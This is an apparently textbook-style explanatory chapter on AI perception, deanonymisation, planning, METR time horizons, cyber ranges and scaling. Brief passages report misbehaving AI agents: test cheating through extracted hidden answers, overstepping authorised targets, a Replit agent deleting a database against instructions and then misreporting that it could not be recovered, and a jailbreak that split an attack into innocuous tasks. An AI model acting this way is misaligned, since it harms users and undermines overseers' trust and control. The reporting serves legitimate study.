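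Realistic numbers show how much the base rate matters. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of people, at a threshold where F was 0.1%. Imagine that an airport uses it to check a million passengers against a watch list, and that 1,000 of them are on the list. The algorithm finds nearly all 1,000, but it also flags about 1,000 of the other passengers, so half its matches are wrong. If only ten passengers are on the list, it still flags about 1,000 others, and about 99% of its matches are wrong. (Both examples ignore W, which would be small.)

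Many police searches have no threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, however low their scores are. As Grother and colleagues note, a search for someone who is not in the database will then always produce false candidates, and a person has to reject them all. The scores can mislead that person. A "93%" score measures how similar two templates are. As the Florida complaint explains, it does not mean there is a 93% chance that the candidate is the suspect. That chance also depends on who is in the database.

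### Harms from accurate recognition

Accurate recognition creates competence-based hazards, and face recognition now works very well on good photographs. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation at a technical meeting, Grother (2026) described adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searching it with ten algorithms. The portrait ranked first, with a high score, in searches using photographs of him that included one from 2021 and one in full profile. This demonstration used only one man's face, so it does not give a success rate. Grother also showed that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

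According to Grother, a face search will now always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the search photograph is unaltered and reasonably clear. He adds exceptions, including twins and partly covered faces.

This accuracy helps police find a kidnapped child, but it also makes identifying everyone at a demonstration practical. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* cites a Wired report that users of the Florida system have tried to identify peaceful protesters and that nobody audits the system for misuse. The complaint adds that, according to researchers at Georgetown University's law school, the system's guidelines let officers run a search without reasonable suspicion. A more accurate algorithm would make this problem worse. People also cannot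 easily keep their faces private because, as Grother notes, anyone can copy photographs from social media or take them in public.

A photograph can also reveal where someone was, even if it shows no face and carries no location data. Road markings, plants and building styles all narrow down the possibilities. In 2023 Haas, Skreta and colleagues at Stanford University described PIGEON, a system they trained on street images from GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game. More than 40% of its guesses were within 25 kilometres of the right place, and it won all six games against one of the world's best players. An error of 25 kilometres could leave a stalker with a whole city to search, but a rough location becomes much more useful when combined with other clues, such as a person's job or gym.

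### Identifying people from what they write

Ordinary text holds similar clues. A person who never gives her name online may mention a bus route, a degree and a child's school over several years of posts. Staab and colleagues found that language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy, according to Lermen and colleagues. Du and colleagues later built a system of four cooperating AI agents to infer such traits and reported 85–92% accuracy.

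Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could work out who a writer was. To be able to check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

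The researchers also tested their agent on material from people who had expected some privacy. The AI company Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers ran the agent on interviews with the 33 who had discussed their past research. It gave names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine to be correct, although they could not fully confirm this.

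In a larger experiment, researchers searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the ones that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. They set the threshold so that 99% of the matches returned were correct. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1% of the accounts, while the method based on language models found 45.1%. Most of the gain came from having a model reason about a shortlist of similar profiles, since similarity scores alone found only 4.4%.

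Success also depended on how much people had written. In a test on Reddit, the researchers split each user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match the profiles. With 90% of matches correct, they linked 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled investigator could use the same clues. The main change is the cost. At $1 to $4 per account, an attempt on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which a government or criminal group could easily afford. Model refusals may not prevent this, because the work consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which all have many harmless uses.

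The success rates probably overstate the danger to careful people. Users who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide, and two halves of one person's Reddit history resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. Lermen and colleagues accept both points and cite a study in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

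They argue that their low rate of false matches should carry over to real attacks, but their most striking estimate needs caution. They estimate that even if only 1 in 10,000 people had a matching account, the method could find at least 9% of those accounts, with 90% of its matches correct. In a million searches, that would mean about nine correct matches and one false one. But the test included only 5,000 people with no matching account. Even if none of them received a false match, the true false-match rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,700, which would produce roughly 600 false matches per million searches. The study therefore shows that the method works well when a match is likely to exist, but its evidence is much weaker for searches where almost nobody has one.

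### Harms from mistaken recognition

Recognition errors create incompetence-based hazards. An average error rate can hide failures that fall mainly on certain groups. In a 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

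In high-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults. In US police photographs, American Indians had the highest false match rates.

The two errors have different causes. NIST explains that misses depend heavily on how the photograph is taken. Poor lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height can cause them. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group than to pairs from another. This may be because its training images included too few people from that group. The 2019 results fit this explanation, since several algorithms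 developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Better cameras would therefore reduce misses but leave much of the difference in false matches between groups.

Large differences have persisted in some algorithms. Grother's 2026 presentation included results from one algorithm for men aged 20 to 35. At the same threshold, the false match rate was about 1 in 24,000 for men from an Eastern European country and 1 in 1,550 for men from a West African one. If each man were compared with 100,000 others of his own age and origin, the Eastern European man would get about four false matches and the West African man about 65. Such differences are not inevitable, since even in 2019 a few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches.

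These differences can lead to unequal treatment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators found more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

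### Wrongful arrests

In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that an employee of the sheriff's office had run grainy surveillance images through the state's system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph from a line-up. Dillon's complaint alleges that the police did not tell the court about evidence in his favour. The suspect was reportedly a regular customer, and a search of number plate records had found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

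The complaint argues that the line-up, which looked like independent confirmation, mostly repeated the original error. A face search finds the people in a database who look most like the offender. Police then add photographs of others who resemble the person it found. He is likely to look more like the offender than they do, so a witness may well choose him even if he is innocent. According to the complaint, more than half of the known US cases involved a line-up like this.

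In June 2026, the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that represents Dillon, counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine by March. Both figures are probably too low, because cases can take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, for example, but her case did not become public until April 2026. The totals also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because they don't include arrests that followed a correct match. The harm from a wrongful arrest can be severe. Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail, and the ACLU says he lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

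Having a person check the result is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Grother reports that the best algorithms are far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, and the complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional examiners in simulated searches. A human check is more useful when the person also considers other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time. The police department in Dillon's case already had a written policy that search results were only leads, but according to the complaint, the policy had no requirements for how officers should confirm them.

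US courts have begun to address arrests based on face recognition. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed with a lawsuit against a detective who allegedly relied only on face recognition to identify him. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came early in the case, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

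### Shortcuts in medical images

Medical image classifiers can rely on shortcuts, much as BERT did with shared words. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

In 2018 Zech, Badgeley and colleagues published a study of about 158,000 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from both. Its AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.93 on new images from the same two systems and 0.82 on images from the third.

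The researchers also found that a network could tell which of the hospital systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. This information could help it predict pneumonia, because ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than the others would have scored 0.86 without any information about the patient's lungs. Part of the network's apparent skill at diagnosis may therefore have come from recognising hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem in 2021 with systems for detecting COVID-19, which relied partly on features such as text markers on the X-rays.

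A hospital that tested such a system only on images from the places that supplied its training data would overestimate its ability. The shortcut fails at hospitals where the same clue means something else, and the system may miss sick patients there without warning. Testers can look for shortcuts by using images from new hospitals, or by changing the suspected clue and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

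### What multimodal models can and cannot see

The systems described so far are mostly specialized, but multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, can describe a photograph, read a chart and answer questions about either. Models have improved quickly since the OECD rated AI vision in November 2024. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 84% in August 2025. Groups of human experts had scored between 76% and 89%.

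The same models can fail at tasks that most people find easy. In 2024 Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked four leading models visual questions, such as whether two circles overlapped and how many times two lines crossed. The models averaged about 58%. On ClockBench, a 2025 test of reading analog clocks, people scored 89% and the best model scored 13%. By spring 2026 the best model had reached about 50%, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report*. This rapid improvement is a reason to test the current model before relying on an old list of weaknesses.

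Grother lists very poor images, ageing, children and injuries among the remaining causes of error in specialised face recognition. Algorithms also tend to confuse identical twins, though people who know the twins can often tell them apart. Very small images are more dangerous because they can produce high similarity scores between strangers. An operator may therefore get a high-scoring false match from a blurred image that they expected to return nothing useful.

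### The EU's bans on biometric uses

Most rules for advanced general-purpose models concern what the models could do. The EU's AI Act also bans certain uses of recognition, however simple the system is. These bans have applied since February 2025 and cover four main practices:

- **Collecting faces:** Nobody may use AI to build or expand a face recognition database by gathering images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
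- **Reading emotions:** Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **Inferring sensitive traits:** Nobody may use AI to sort individuals by their biometric data in order to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There is an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data.
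- **Live identification:** Police may not use real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places except for a few purposes. These are searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need approval in advance from a court or independent authority.

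The ban on live identification does not cover searches of recorded images, like the one that led police to Dillon. The Act classes these as high-risk and forbids police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. A police force could argue that a line-up meets this requirement, even if the witness has only repeated the program's mistake. According to the Florida complaint, Detroit and Indiana forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo line-up.

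The bans apply only to biometric data, so they also do not cover some harms that accurate recognition makes possible. For example, a program might find a person's home from the view in a photograph or identify the owner of an anonymous account from their writing. EU data protection law still applies in both cases.

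## Reasoning and planning, and the harms they enable

A face recognition program makes one judgement at a time, and people act on it. A system that can plan works out a series of actions and, if it has the access, carries them out itself. Planning relies on reasoning, which Burnell and colleagues define as drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles. A delivery robot reasons when it concludes that a locked door will stop it, and plans when it decides to collect the key before setting off.

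### What a planning problem consists of

Computer scientists usually define planning in terms that go back to STRIPS, a program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971 to control a robot. A planning problem has three parts:

- The start state, s₀, is the set of facts that are true at the beginning.
- The goal, G, is the set of facts that have to be true at the end.
- The actions are the changes that the planner can make. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before the planner can take it. Its effects are the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a).

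Taking an action in state s leads to a new state s′:

s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action to a state removes the facts that the action makes false, then adds the ones it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from s₀ and ends in a state that contains every fact in G, with each action's preconditions met when it is applied.

The standard teaching example is Blocksworld. Blocks stand on a table, and a hand can move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

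The only kind of action is moving a block x from y to z. Its preconditions are that x is on y and that x and z are both clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them. (The table always counts as clear.) The move makes "x is on z" and "y is clear" true, and makes "x is on y" and "z is clear" false. Three moves solve the problem:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | C is on A; A and B are on the table |
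| 1 | Move C from A to the table | A, B and C are all on the table |
| 2 | Move B from the table to C | B is on C; A and C are on the table |
| 3 | Move A from the table to B | A is on B, B is on C, and C is on the table |

A planner that handles the two goals one at a time has difficulty here. If it gets A onto B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, A ends up at the bottom of a tower of three. Computer scientists call this problem the Sussman anomaly, and several planning programs of the early 1970s failed to solve it.

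Trial and error quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, but ten blocks have nearly 59 million. Classical planners, programs written specifically for such problems, therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising ones first.

Under this definition, an agent told to free up disk space could delete a company's accounts and still have a valid plan, because the goal lists only what must be true at the end and nobody had specified that the accounts must still exist.

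### How well language models plan

In 2022 Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University released PlanBench, a benchmark in which language models write plans for problems described in words. A program then checks whether the steps reach the goal, so the model gets credit for any valid plan. In early tests, GPT-4 solved only about 35% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model the group had tested by September 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, solved about 63%.

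The group also made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the actions and facts unrelated names, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". The logic stays the same, and a classical planner solves both versions equally easily, but no ordinary language model solved even 5% of the renamed problems. This suggests that the models were relying on the many descriptions of stacking blocks in their training data, much as the X-ray classifier relied on signs of which hospital an image came from. The result does not prove that they couldn't plan at all, because misleading names also make a problem harder to follow.

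Reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones, but only about 24% of longer problems with six to 20 blocks. It recognised 27% of the problems that had no solution and often produced an impossible plan for the others. It was also expensive, at about 42 cents per problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved each Blocksworld problem in a fraction of a second.

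In November 2025 Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared three newer models with LAMA, a strong classical planner, on harder problems from an international planning competition. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, solved about as many as LAMA when the names in the problems were meaningful. When the researchers replaced them with meaningless names, all three models solved fewer problems, but the drop was smaller than in earlier studies.

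All these tests give the model the exact effect of each action. Outside a puzzle, a planner usually has to discover some of the rules as it goes, and newer tests include this difficulty. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests work on an ordinary computer, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

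### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that reasoning models fail completely once problems become complex enough. They tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step, including a version of Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767.

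On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed completely, these models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

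Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the language model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but it made three serious objections to the scoring:

- Apple marked an answer correct only if the model wrote out every move. For the largest towers, the full list would not fit within the model's output limit, and some models said that they were stopping for this reason.
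- Some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of characters have to cross a river by boat under certain restrictions, had no solution. The models scored zero for failing to solve them.
- When the reply asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, instead of the moves themselves, they wrote it correctly.

The River Crossing objection is well supported. In July 2025 Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles, and the models easily handled cases with more than 100 pairs. The output limit explains less of the failure on the Tower of Hanoi. When the researchers let models solve that puzzle a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, the models still began to fail at around eight disks, which can be solved in only 255 moves.

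Part of the apparent collapse may come from small errors adding up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of writing n correct moves in a row is pⁿ. At a constant 99.9% accuracy per move, it would complete the seven-move puzzle 99% of the time, the 1,023-move puzzle 36% of the time and the 32,767-move puzzle practically never. Accumulated errors do not explain why the models reasoned less as the puzzles got harder, which is the Apple study's most interesting finding.

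The result with the short program probably matters most for risk assessment. A person who wanted 32,767 correct moves would also write a program. An assessor who tests a model without its usual tools may conclude that it cannot do something the deployed product can do.

### METR's time horizon

Most work, unlike puzzles, has no natural measure of difficulty, so METR uses the time a task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

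To calculate it, METR first pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to a few very slow ones. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

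P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the standard capability formula again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty.

With natural logarithms and an illustrative β of 1, the formula simplifies to P = h/(h + t). A model with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 29% of 40-hour tasks. The horizon, like an ADeLe score, is therefore not a hard limit.

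Estimates of the horizon have grown very quickly. The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
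| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

AI models' time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days when counting only models released since 2024. That month, Cotra predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours.

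In November, METR published new results in a post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

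The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on its existing tasks unreliable, because the best models fail too few of them. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in that set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed the set of tasks in January. METR (2026) also later corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some recent models' estimates.

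METR's average human completion times leave out people who tried a task and failed, so hard tasks can look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

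Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. METR reports that GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between two and 30 minutes of human time. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

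Deciding what counts as success is also a problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Cheating is a source of error for assessors, but it is also evidence of capability, since finding a way around a test can require considerable planning.

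### From test tasks to real work

METR warns that a long horizon does not mean AI can do most jobs. Its tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. They also suit someone with no background in the project, whereas an experienced employee relies on past conversations and knowledge of the company. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

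The November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and coding.

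Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is very large. He estimated METR horizons for recent models from their scores on Epoch AI's combined index, then compared them with company data on real research work. At 80% reliability, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this difference could come from his conversion between the two scales, but OpenAI's November 2026 report on its own research also suggests a large gap. In October, its agents completed unaided about 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, which is far less than a working week.

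These findings are less reassuring about harmful work than they may seem, because some harmful goals are easy to check. For example, it is easy to tell whether a password worked or whether stolen money arrived. Skill at checkable tasks should carry over to such goals better than to running a political campaign or choosing a research direction.

### Evidence of planning inside networks

A model could produce a good plan one step at a time, without representing any later step in advance. Researchers have looked inside networks to see whether this happens.

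In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line that ended with "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended with "rabbit". They found that its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" before it had written the first word of the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance rather than improvising until it needed one, even though it produces text one token at a time.

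They then changed this activity to test its effect. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending with "green", even though the word did not rhyme. The model had therefore picked the last word early and chosen the words before it to lead there. In a sample of 25 poems, the inserted word appeared at the end of the line about 70% of the time.

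The computer game Sokoban provides evidence of planning over more steps. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to play it by rewarding success, without building in any procedure for planning. The network solved more levels when they gave it extra computing steps before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that it often walked in circles at the start of a level, but did so less when given extra computing steps.

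Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the same type of network in 2025. They could read from its internal activity the route it would take and the direction in which it would later push each box. These routes grew over successive computing steps, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When the researchers altered the internal route, the network usually followed the altered version. This meets a demanding standard for planning, since the network represented future actions, improved its choice of them and then acted on them.

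Both studies show that a network can plan without leaving a written trace, so a monitor that reads only a model's visible reasoning could miss some of its planning. Both cases are small, though. A line of verse is a very short plan, and the Sokoban network can only play Sokoban. Neither study shows that a language model can work out a week-long project without writing anything down.

### How planning changes the possible harms

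Planning can combine steps that are harmless on their own into something harmful. Looking up who approves payments at a company, finding out when the finance director is travelling, and drafting an invoice are all ordinary office work, but in the right order they amount to fraud. A filter that examines one request at a time may not flag any of them.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic believed the Chinese state was backing the hackers, who had divided the work into small tasks and told the model it was helping a security company with legitimate tests. According to Anthropic, the AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The hackers still supplied much of the overall strategy, but models that plan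 better could increasingly do this for them.

A planner can also recover from failure. If each of a project's ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, a system that gives up at the first failure completes the project only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A system that notices each failure and can retry once completes each step 99% of the time and the whole project about 90% of the time. This assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first and that the first did no lasting damage. The assumption fails if the first attempt sets off an alarm that brings in a security guard, which is one reason why detecting an attack early is valuable.

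Planning also reduces the need for skilled people. Complex crimes often require specialists, who are expensive and may refuse or go to the police. An AI agent that can do a week of expert work gives the same ability to someone who could not recruit specialists, and its owner can run many copies at once. Other obstacles remain, such as obtaining physical materials or getting into a guarded building.

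In all these examples, a person has a harmful goal, but a capable planner can also overstep its limits while pursuing a legitimate one. OpenAI tested how often its models went beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, never did. Stronger planning therefore does not by itself make a system more likely to overstep its limits, but it can increase the damage when a system does.

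### The Zero Energy cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out an entire cyberattack by themselves. It uses cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated networks built by experts. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that represents a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results on the hardest.

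The designers of earlier ranges planted a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy has no such path, and its security controls are stronger. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
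|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability, which includes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general instruction.

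The number of runs is small but informative. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this network is probably higher than that. The cost may matter even more. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, so an attacker could succeed with a model far less reliable than 78%.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company's security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack and shut it out. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Zero Energy is only one network, so the result doesn't give a success rate for companies in general.

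The models also had no human help, which a real attacker could provide. The test therefore supports the specific conclusion that these models can plan and carry out a long attack on a well-secured but undefended network for a few hundred dollars. Earlier evidence also pointed to rapid progress. In February 2026, AISI estimated that models' time horizon for cybersecurity tasks, at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months. The previous November, it had estimated eight months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports.

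### Plans that rest on a false picture

A plan is correct only if the planner is right about the current state and about what its actions do. If it is wrong about either, the plan can be logical at every step and still end in disaster. This is an incompetence-based hazard, and good planning can make it worse by carrying a mistake through many steps before anyone notices.

In July 2025, Ars Technica reported that Gemini CLI, a Google agent that carries out typed commands on a user's computer, had destroyed a user's files. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out the agent and asked it to move his files into a new folder. Its command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. When Windows receives a command to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it may rename the file instead. Each file therefore took the same new name and replaced the one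 before it.

Under the formal definition, "the folder exists" was a precondition of every move. The agent had added this fact to its picture of the world because the first action should have made it true, but it never checked. Listing the disk's contents after the first command would have revealed the mistake before any file was lost.

False beliefs can also interfere with repairs. In the same month, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite his instructions not to change anything. It then told him that the data could not be restored. He tried anyway and recovered the data, which would have stayed lost if he had believed the agent.

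Attackers face the same problem. In the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Defenders would be unwise to rely on this delay, because developers are working hard to make agents check their own work. The models that solved Zero Energy were already testing their hypotheses by experiment.

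Someone who deploys an agent for ordinary work can limit the damage without waiting for a better model. The scaffold can require the agent to confirm the result of each step before taking the next. It can also make a backup before any deletion and require a person's approval for irreversible actions. Either of the first two precautions would have saved Gupta's files.

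## Whether capabilities appear suddenly as models grow

GPT-6 Astra broke through the Zero Energy network much sooner than AISI had expected, after its predecessor had failed every time. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic warned of surprises like this in 2022, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Developers can predict quite accurately how well a larger model will do overall, but they often can't predict which tasks it will be able to do. A company could therefore train and even release a model before anyone knew it had a dangerous ability.

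Loss changes predictably as models grow. It measures how badly a model guesses the next token in text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 90% gives 0.11, 50% gives 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all the tokens in the test text, and lower is better.

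As Kearns explains, loss falls smoothly when developers increase a model's size, training data and computation in the right proportions. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published one of the best known:

L = (c/N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and c is a constant. The formula applies when data and computation are plentiful. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 16%, whether the model grows from 100 million weights to 1 billion or from 10 billion to 100 billion. OpenAI later used a similar formula to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

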